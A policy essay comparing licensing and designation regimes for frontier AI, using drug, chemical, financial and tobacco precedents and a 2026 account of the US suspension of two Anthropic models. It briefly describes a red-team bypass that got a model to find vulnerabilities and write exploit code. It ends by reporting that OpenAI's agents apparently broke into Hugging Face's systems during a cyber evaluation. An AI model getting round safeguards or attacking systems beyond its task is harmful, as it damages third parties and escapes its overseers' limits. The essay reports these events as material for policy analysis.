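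The benefits were also larger than Peltzman thought. The amendments required manufacturers to show that drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 worked too. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 such products (31%) ineffective. Doctors had evidently kept prescribing them. The products included many combinations of old ingredients, so the figure does not directly contradict Peltzman's results for new drugs, but it casts doubt on his assumption that doctors learn quickly from experience.

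This review succeeded partly because of *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), in which the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval without a hearing when the company had no proper trials to offer. The company in that case got a hearing because it had submitted some evidence. Without the ruling, the FDA might have had to hold thousands of hearings on drugs that nobody had properly tested.

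Peltzman's estimate probably overstates what a licence would cost AI developers in one respect, since the AI proposals focus on danger and do not require developers to prove that a model is useful, which is what makes many drug trials so large. But delay may cost AI developers more than it costs drug companies. Six months is half the commercial life of a model that is competitive for only a year, but a small part of the 15 years for which a medicine might sell well.

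Delay sometimes prevents harm as well, so anyone counting the useful products that licensing delays should also count the harmful ones. Britain approved several useful heart medicines years before the United States did. It also approved another heart medicine, practolol, which the FDA never approved. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and came off the general market in the mid-1970s.

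### Supplements and the ephedra case

By contrast, the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 requires the government to prove every element of its claim that a supplement is unsafe. Courts must decide the question afresh instead of deferring to the FDA.

Ephedra, a herb that people took to lose weight and improve athletic performance, became the main test of this law. It contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure. The FDA proposed a dose limit in June 1997 after receiving hundreds of reports of harm. In 1999 GAO criticised the evidence for the limit, and the FDA withdrew most of the proposal the next year.

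Much of the missing evidence was in the companies' files. Supplement makers did not have to pass on reports of harm, and Metabolife, a leading seller, had received more than 14,000 complaints about its product when it handed them over in 2002. Congress first required supplement companies to report serious cases in 2006.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke. That month the research organisation RAND published a review of clinical trials, which found that ephedra produced only modest short-term weight loss and raised the risk of heart palpitations and of psychiatric and stomach symptoms two- to threefold. The FDA issued a ban in February 2004, which took effect that April.

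Nutraceutical, a supplement company, then argued that the FDA had no good evidence about doses of 10 milligrams or less. A federal judge in Utah agreed in April 2005. She also held that the FDA should not have weighed the risks against the benefits, because this in effect made companies prove that their product had some benefit. An appeals court reversed her decision in August 2006. It held that a risk can be "unreasonable" only in relation to a benefit, and that the FDA had proven its case at every dose by a preponderance of the evidence. In 2007, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

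An AI developer could easily use the low-dose argument. If a regulator proved that Larch was dangerous, the developer could offer a version with an extra filter and argue that the regulator had no evidence about that version. A designation law should therefore let a finding against one model cover its close variants unless the developer shows that they are safer.

The legal position was different for phenylpropanolamine, a similar stimulant used in over-the-counter diet pills and cold remedies, which come under drug law. Doctors had reported strokes among its users, and the FDA would not classify it as safe without better data, so manufacturers paid for a study at Yale of 702 stroke patients and 1,376 other people. The study found that women who had taken the diet pills were about 16 times as likely to have had a stroke. The FDA received the results in May 2000 and asked companies that November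 to stop selling the ingredient. They largely complied.

Phenylpropanolamine and ephedra differed in more than the law that applied to them. The makers of phenylpropanolamine were mostly large drug companies with reputations to protect and substitutes to sell, whereas some ephedra companies depended on ephedra. Phenylpropanolamine had also stayed on the market for many years while the FDA's question about it was open. Still, manufacturers paid for the decisive study of phenylpropanolamine, but for ephedra the government had to assemble the evidence itself.

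### Four financial companies

The financial example concerns companies instead of products. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators that can designate a nonbank financial company as important enough to threaten the whole economy. The Federal Reserve then supervises that company more strictly.

The legal test looks easy to meet, because the council has to find only that serious financial trouble at a company "could" threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital in 2013 and MetLife in 2014.

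The Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision on MetLife took 17 months from the first notice. The council's staff met the company 12 times and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). The council then voted 9–1 to designate the company.

The court cancelled the designation, even though the law allowed it to do so only if the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The council had promised in its published guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble. In MetLife's case, it assumed the company would get into trouble and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach.

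The council had also added up the money that others could lose without estimating how much they would lose or how this would hurt the economy. For example, it left out $48.7 billion of collateral. The judge wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the statute did not expressly require it to.

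A regulator could easily make all three errors with AI. It might promise in its guidance to consider how likely an attack is, then find that it can measure only what a model can do. It might add up Larch's users and virology scores without explaining how they would lead to deaths. It might also treat the cost of a halt as irrelevant when lives are at stake. The FRONTIER Act gives courts the same deferential standard of review as in the MetLife case, where deference did not protect an agency that broke its own rules. Congress could reduce the risk by stating whether the regulator has to estimate likelihood and cost.

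By October 2018 none of the four designations remained. *The Last SIFI*, Kress's critical essay on the final release, argues that GE Capital, AIG and MetLife shrank or simplified themselves to escape their designations. On that view, the regime partly worked, because its purpose was to make these companies less dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* is more cautious about AIG, because the company did most of its restructuring before the council designated it.

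Prudential's assets grew by 17% after designation and its derivatives by 37%, according to Kress, who thinks the company calculated that it could wait for a friendlier council. The council released Prudential from designation after new members had taken over and it had revised its estimate of how many customers would cash in their policies during a crisis. It also cited lower debt relative to capital, smaller exposures to the largest banks and changes in state regulation, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The new administration had already dropped the council's appeal in the MetLife case.

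The rules have kept changing with the government. In 2019 the council adopted a requirement to weigh costs and benefits, which it removed in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed restoring the requirement and acting only against threats of "severe damage" to the economy (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the proposal as consistent with the MetLife ruling. The council was still working on the final version in July (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026).

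The same law sets an automatic threshold for banks. Any bank with more than $250 billion in assets comes under stricter standards, without the council having to prove anything about it. In 2018 ten insurers and three other non-banks were also above that size, but none was under the stricter standards once Prudential left the regime. Some of this difference is justified because depositors can empty a bank in days, while insurance customers usually cannot withdraw their money so quickly.

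An asset threshold is harder to challenge in court than a regulator's designation, but Congress can change it. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold but far above the old one. People disagree about whether stricter standards would have saved the bank, since its supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they knew about.

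### How well the parallels fit AI

The regulators with the burden of proof had to be patient, and even then they often lost:

| Case | Who had the burden | Start | First appeal decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | EPA | 1979 | 1991 | The court rejected most of the ban |
| Ephedra | FDA | 1997 | 2006 | The court upheld the ban |
| MetLife | Financial council | July 2013 | March 2016 | The court cancelled the designation |
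| Flubendiamide | Makers, under a conditional registration | January 2016 | July 2016 | The EPA's appeals board upheld the cancellation |

Four cases are too few to establish an average, and commentators tend to remember the regulators' worst defeats. But the fastest case in which the regulator had the burden still took two years and eight months, while Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 in 16 months. A regulator working at the council's speed would finish its proceedings against a model after most customers had stopped using it.

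The proceedings can still be useful, since a finding about one model could support a case against its successors. But temporary orders matter more for AI than they did for asbestos. Regulators have time to prepare their evidence when a cancer takes 30 years to develop, although many people suffer from the exposure in the meantime, but they do not have that time with a cyberattack.

The EPA, however, faced tens of thousands of untested chemicals, while only a few companies release frontier models. An authority could therefore review every frontier model already on sale, which would make an exemption like TSCA's for existing products much less necessary in an AI law. A permanent exemption might also do less damage than it did with chemicals, because old models fall out of use while asbestos stays dangerous. Models with published weights are the exception, because people can keep them and improve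 them with new tools long after their developers have replaced them.

The main difference between AI and these industries is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. TSCA largely exempts small quantities of new chemicals that companies make for research. An AI law that copied this exemption would not cover internal use and testing, where the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began.

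The closest precedent is probably the American rule on drug trials. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and supporting evidence, then wait 30 days. The trial can then start unless the agency has put it on hold because the risk seems unreasonable. For Larch, the plan would cover where the model runs, what it can access and who can shut it down.

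## Agency workload under each regime

The 30-day wait before a drug trial protects patients only if the FDA reads the plan in time. An AI agency would likewise need enough staff under either regime, but its workload would differ. Under licensing, the workload is the number of applications multiplied by the hours each review takes. Under designation, the agency has to screen every system lightly and then handle a few contested cases, each of which can take much longer than a licence review.

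### An invented example

Suppose the law covers 40 new models a year. Reviewing a licence application takes 2,000 hours, screening a model takes 200, and a contested designation takes 15,000, including any hearing and court case. These figures are hypothetical.

Licensing: 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 hours

Designation with three contests: 40 × 200 + 3 × 15,000 = 53,000 hours

Each further contest adds 15,000 hours to the agency's workload under designation. The two regimes require equal hours at about five contests (4.8), and with six contests designation takes 98,000 hours.

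Now suppose the law counts each update as a new model, which makes five times as many:

| | 40 models | 200 models |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 80,000 hours | 400,000 hours |
| Designation, three contests | 53,000 hours | 85,000 hours |
| Designation, 7.5% of models contested | 53,000 hours | 265,000 hours |
| Contests at which the regimes are equal | 4.8 | 24 |

Designation gains a lot from the change if the updates lead to no new contests, but nothing if they are contested as often as the original models were. In both columns, the two regimes take the same number of agency hours when the agency contests 12% of models, because screening a model instead of licensing it saves 1,800 hours, or 12% of the hours a contested case takes.

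The example leaves out refused applicants who go to court. If two did and each case also took 15,000 hours, licensing 40 models would take 110,000 hours, and the break-even point would rise to nearly seven contests. These cases would probably be shorter, though, because the developer has the burden of persuasion and the agency already has a file on the model.

Licensing work is also easier to predict. A licence applicant wants to submit a complete, readable file because it earns nothing during the review. A developer contesting a designation keeps selling during the case, so it gains from prolonging it. If developers know that the agency has the resources for only two contested cases a year, a third developer may contest its designation simply because the agency cannot defend it.

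### Twenty-six million tobacco products

The number of "models" can grow far more than fivefold if the law defines a product narrowly. A US court order gave makers of e-cigarettes and some other tobacco products already on the market until 9 September 2020 to apply for the FDA's permission. According to the FDA (2023), companies applied for nearly 6.7 million products by the deadline, and later applications brought the total to nearly 26 million. One company accounted for about 17 million because it sold e-liquids in various sizes, nicotine strengths and flavours, and the FDA treated each combination as a separate product. Under the same rule, a developer that offered Larch in four sizes, with three sets of safeguards and ten updates a year, would file 120 applications a year.

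Even at one hour each, reviewing the first 6.7 million products would have taken about 4,200 people a full year. Yet Woodcock and Zeller (2021), in *FDA Makes Significant Progress in Science-Based Public Health Application Review*, reported that the FDA had acted on over 90% of the first applications within a year. By March 2023 it had decided on more than 99% of all 26 million products and had authorised 23 new e-cigarette products and devices. It rejected millions of others by refusing incomplete applications or denying permission. The company with 17 million products had left out the environmental assessments, so the FDA refused its applications before any scientific review.

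A licensing authority can work quickly because it can refuse applicants that submit too little evidence, whereas a designating agency could not remove a product from the market just because its maker had filled in a form badly.

The percentages overstate the FDA's progress, however, because a rejected form counts as much as a full review of a leading brand. The FDA did not reach a decision on Juul, one of the best-known e-cigarettes, until June 2022, and Juul stayed on sale in the meantime. Zeller (2021) explained in *FDA’s Progress on Review of Tobacco Product Applications* that products whose makers applied on time could remain on the market for up to a year during the review, although the FDA could still take enforcement action against them. Like the EU's rule for listed chemicals, this default removes much of the benefit of licensing.

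### The queue for new chemicals

Since 2016, the default for new chemicals in the United States has been the opposite, and they must wait for the EPA's decision. The agency had previously made a risk determination on only about 20% of submissions, so having to make one for every submission increased its workload about fivefold, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

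The EPA had 540 cases under review on 1 July 2025. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 584 in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June. These totals include cases that are not yet late. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a tracker by the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, leaves out exemption requests and shows the delay more clearly. Of 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Companies cause some of the delay. In July 2025, a third of the pending notices were waiting for companies to send information or sign an order.

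The EPA's queue grew while filings were low, so a surge in applications does not explain it. Companies filed 450 notices in fiscal 2017 and only 192 in fiscal 2024, according to the agency's yearly figures. In fiscal 2025 the EPA received 154 premanufacture notices, the main type, and completed 135, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

The EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. It completed 2,299 notices between the 2016 amendments and July 2025, with these results:

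| Result | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| Kept off the market | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 473 | 21% |

A licensing authority for AI might also spend most of its time negotiating conditions, such as which safeguards a model must have. This takes longer than simply approving or rejecting a license, so the hypothetical 2,000 hours may be too few.

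In a survey by the trade association SOCMA, 70% of responding manufacturers said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays (SOCMA, *TSCA Section 5 Reform Critical to American Manufacturing*, 2026). SOCMA was lobbying for faster reviews when it published the survey, so the figure is probably too high, but delays must have led some companies to give up on useful chemicals.

The EPA is also late in reviewing and regulating chemicals already on sale, where it has the burden of proof. A consent decree requires it to finish eleven risk evaluations in 2026, and by late June it had finished one, according to Duvall and colleagues. In August 2020 it completed its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane, which it found to pose an unreasonable risk. The law then gave it two years to issue a final rule, but it still had not done so in June 2026. Because the agency is overstretched, the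 solvent remains on sale while new chemicals that may be harmless are kept off the market.

### Eight air pollutants in twenty years

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set emission standards for them. Factories could emit a substance until the agency acted, as under a designation regime. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated seven. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* treats this record as a failure to reduce emissions. Congress then wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law, which would have taken the agency more than 470 years at its earlier pace.

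Besides lacking staff, officials had a good reason not to list a substance with no known safe dose. Every standard had to protect health with an ample margin of safety, which for such a substance could have meant closing factories. An AI agency might similarly hesitate to designate a model if designation automatically took it off the market.

Congress could follow the 1990 example by listing dangerous capabilities in an AI statute. The agency would then have to show only that Larch has a listed capability, not that the capability deserves restriction. The pollutant list has hardly changed since 1990 and now has 188 entries, according to EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications*. A list of AI capabilities would need to be revised much more often, and a list of named models would be useless within months.

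### What the AI agencies can afford

The number of models above the proposed thresholds is uncertain, partly because developers often keep their computing figures secret. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that frontier models appear on a timescale of months. Anthropic alone assessed Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September 2026. If five developers kept up that pace, an agency would see 60 models a year, not counting minor updates. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more developers than one of 10^26.

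The main American body for testing these models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In November it had no permanent head. Its team for assessing frontier models was not hiring at the end of September, according to NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the centre.

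According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American centre also has a loan that raises its funds for the year to about $15 million. The UK AI Security Institute still has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Transformer adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Neither body can license or designate a model.

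The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. In 2024, the European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, but many of them work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act.

Suppose each hour of work in the invented example costs $250, including computing, security and legal support. Licensing 40 models would then cost $20 million, designation with three contests about $13 million, and licensing 200 models $100 million. A House bill would give the American centre $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). On these assumptions, the bill would pay for licensing 40 models and leave nothing for the centre's other work.

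An itemised proposal for an enlarged centre would cost more than the House bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. Staffing is another limit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the government struggles to hire people who can test models because private companies pay them much more.

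### Fees, tiers, exemptions and private reviewers

Fees are the simplest remedy. At $250 an hour, a licence review costs $500,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Fees work less well for designation. A contested case would cost $3.75 million, and an agency that collected this sum only when it won would have a financial reason to pursue weak cases. An annual levy on all large developers would avoid that problem.

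Either kind of fee needs secure legal authority, because an agency cannot easily hire specialists for years of work with funding that may soon stop. The EPA's power to charge fees for chemical reviews was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended it by only about ten weeks, to 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

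Priority tiers would save more hours. The American Thoracic Society's *FDA Releases List of 6 Million Deemed Tobacco Products Under Review* (2021) reports that the FDA planned to start with the products that had the greatest effect on public health. If an AI authority gave ten models a full review and the other 30 a 500-hour review, its workload would fall from 80,000 hours to 35,000, less than under designation with three contests. But the authority would have to sort the models before it knew much about them, and a dangerous model in the lower tier would get only a quarter of the usual review hours. A model that shows clear signs of danger during a short review should therefore move to full review automatically.

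Exemptions for minor updates matter most if the law would otherwise require a review of every update. U.S. chemicals law has a similar exemption for substances that a company makes in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. The EPA is supposed to review requests for this exemption within 30 days. Together with other exemption requests, they make up over half of its new-chemical applications. The American Chemistry Council complains about the full reviews but says that the low-volume ones are progressing. Exemption reviews are not a formality, since by July 2025 the EPA had denied 369 of 2,592 completed requests, or 14%.

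If an AI authority spent 2,000 hours on each of the 40 original models in the example and 100 hours on each of the 160 updates, it would need 96,000 hours instead of 400,000. Because small improvements add up, the authority would still need to review each model in full periodically. The exemption should also let developers fix security flaws immediately, because a rule that delays a safety fix by 30 days would do harm.

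Private reviewers could take over most of the remaining hours, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would. If they did the main reviews, the agency might spend 200 hours checking each of 40 reports and repeat four reviews in full, totaling 16,000 hours. Sexton warns that reviewers paid by developers could become rubber stamps and would have more trouble than a government agency getting classified information. They would also compete with the agency for the same few experts. The agency would therefore have to repeat some reviews at random, and it would need the capacity to do reviews itself in order to judge whether the private ones were good.

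### Which failure is worse

Suppose the agency has only the American centre's $10 million, which buys 40,000 hours. Under licensing, it can review 20 of the 40 models, and the other 20 wait. Under designation, it can screen all 40 and contest two of the three models it suspects, so the third stays on sale. Understaffing therefore causes false clearances under designation and mainly false halts under licensing.

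If a year's delay causes a loss of *C* per model and nearly all the waiting models are safe, the licensing queue causes a loss of about 20*C*. Leaving the suspect model unchallenged causes an expected loss of *L* multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. If *L* is 999*C*, this exceeds the loss from the queue once the chance is above 2%. An agency would be unlikely to prepare a 15,000-hour case against a model less likely than that to be dangerous, so for catastrophic risks, understaffed designation does more harm than understaffed licensing. If *L* were only 9*C*, the licensing queue would do more harm even if the suspect model were certain to be dangerous, which is another reason to keep ordinary systems out of licensing.

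A backlog of licence applications would also be easier to notice than a backlog of designations. Chemical companies count their delayed applications and press Congress for faster reviews. Nobody can count the designations an agency never started, and the companies that would lose from them do not want the agency better staffed. The EPA's list of air pollutants still had only eight entries when Congress intervened after 20 years.

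But pressure to shorten a queue can also lead to false clearances under licensing. If the authority halved its review time to 1,000 hours, it could review all 40 models with the same staff but would miss more of the dangerous ones. A law that treated a missed deadline as approval would be worse, because it would clear models that nobody had reviewed. Under that rule, the 416 overdue chemicals in the EPA's queue would already be on the market.

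## The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face break-in

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, although it had neither a licensing law nor a designation law for AI. The suspension may have been unnecessary. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no authority was in a position to prevent it. These cases are the closest available evidence on how either regime would apply to real frontier models, but they are too few and too unusual to establish how it would normally work.

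### Eighteen days under an export order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners.

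*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". However, the final text states that nothing in the section on testing authorises mandatory licensing. This statement covers only that section, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Agencies had 60 days to set up the scheme, so it was probably still unfinished when the first dispute arose.

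Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had given notice of the release several times and that the government did not object. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law defined the effect of the government's silence, so Anthropic could not rely on either the lack of objection or the reported approval.

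Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

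On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for named organisations on a list he could change at any time, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the withdrawal letter, report that Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also built a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government computing power for tests and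 earlier access to its most capable models. The June executive order had invited developers to do some of this voluntarily, but Anthropic made its promises while its main product was off the market.

### The legal power and the burden of proof

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department's export bureau tell a single company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public rule-making.

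The result was a mixture of the two regimes:

| | Licensing | Designation | The June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the authority acts | The model waits | The model is on sale | The model was on sale |
| Who must persuade | The developer | The authority | The developer, once the letter arrived |
| What they must show | That the system is below the danger line | That the system is above the danger line | No published test |
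| Time limit | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | "Until further notice" |

Like a designating agency, Commerce chose its target and timing, but it did not have to prove its case to anyone first. Anthropic then had the burden of a licence applicant, but no list of requirements to meet. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

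Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

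Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report and confirmed that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

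These tests, which are Anthropic's own, suggest that the bypass gave attackers nothing new on the tasks Amazon tried, but they do not rule out that the same bypass could unlock the abilities that only Mythos 5 has.

The government may have had better evidence than it shared. A senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered. Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that Commerce's centre for testing AI models does such assessments. But Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government treated as inadequate in its order.

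### Whether access to a model is an export

Lawyers also doubted that the export rules applied. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. Mayer Brown points out that the export bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

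Commerce's best reply may be that someone could distill a model, copying its abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the export rules do not treat giving a foreign national a program's "object code" (the form a computer runs) as an export of the underlying technology, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

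Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. He calls the legal authority plausible but the letter "standardless".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A short-lived order can therefore do a lot of damage without a court ever ruling on whether it was lawful.

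### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had found the bypass and officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, they used export controls reluctantly after Amodei refused. One official called the order "a last resort" (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another complained that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

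A developer's attitude is a poor basis for deciding whether its AI system is too dangerous, because no test can measure attitude and other companies cannot learn from such a ruling what they have to do. A regulator may still reasonably trust a developer less if it dismisses a warning.

A more serious reason appeared only in the press. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not find out what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

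That suspicion is important in judging whether the halt was justified. An 18-day halt loses about 5% of a year's benefits. If an attack is equally likely on any day of the year, the halt prevents only about 5% of the expected harm, so justifying it requires the same probability of danger as justifying a year-long halt. Weaker evidence can justify a brief halt if the danger is concentrated in those days, for example because attackers have a bypass that the developer is about to close. This may have been true in June, but the government published nothing to support it.

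The order was also much broader than the problem. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it because defenders had lost the models too. Rozenshtein points out that controls on Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The eventual solution was a better filter. Lutnick could impose a licence requirement under export law, but a regulator with the power to order a better filter, and to limit cyber requests in the meantime, could probably have removed most of the danger without taking Fable 5 away from everybody else.

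The episode may also have taught developers to say less about their models. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that Anthropic had written the government's legal case itself by describing its product as a munition. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Under a designation regime, developers will give fewer warnings if those warnings are the easiest evidence against them. Basing the danger threshold on test results would reduce this problem, provided that developers are required to run the tests.

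### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI also limited access to a model, GPT-5.6, because officials asked it to, though they issued no order. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as CNA reported. Without an order, OpenAI had no decision to appeal and no standard to meet.

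Officials suggested this would continue. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how he could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal to limit their models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this a licensing system in disguise and considers it worse than an open one. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that a statute would at least require the government to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons, let companies appeal and stay within limits set by Congress. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to end the suspension of its models, and the public learned about Amazon's role from the press.

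The description fits Kessler's testimony and the GPT-5.6 request well. Cato also claims that companies that refuse the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case does not support this, because Anthropic took part in pre-release testing and the government stopped its models anyway. This is arguably a worse defect than retaliation, since even a developer that cooperates cannot know whether it may proceed. But Cato is probably too generous to formal licensing. Congress gave the EPA clear deadlines for reviewing new chemicals, yet hundreds of applicants are still waiting.

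People who are friendlier to regulation also want Congress to act. On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

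Most of what went wrong in June therefore counts against designation without a published standard, not against designation in general. With a published danger threshold, Commerce would have had to choose between two claims. The first is that any bypass makes a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic replies that this would stop every new frontier model, because nobody knows how to build one that resists all bypasses. The second is that this bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, which Amazon's report alone does not seem to establish. Anthropic could have responded to either claim, and other developers could have planned around it.

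Even under a well-drafted law, the same suspension could begin and end before anyone ruled on the evidence. The order lasted 18 days, which is less time than the FRONTIER Act allows for a hearing on a provisional order. Anthropic's later draft bill would avoid this by making the government persuade a judge first. But if attackers really were using the bypass, they could have kept using it until the judge ruled.

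### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that its systems had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had probably carried out the attack during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later described this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

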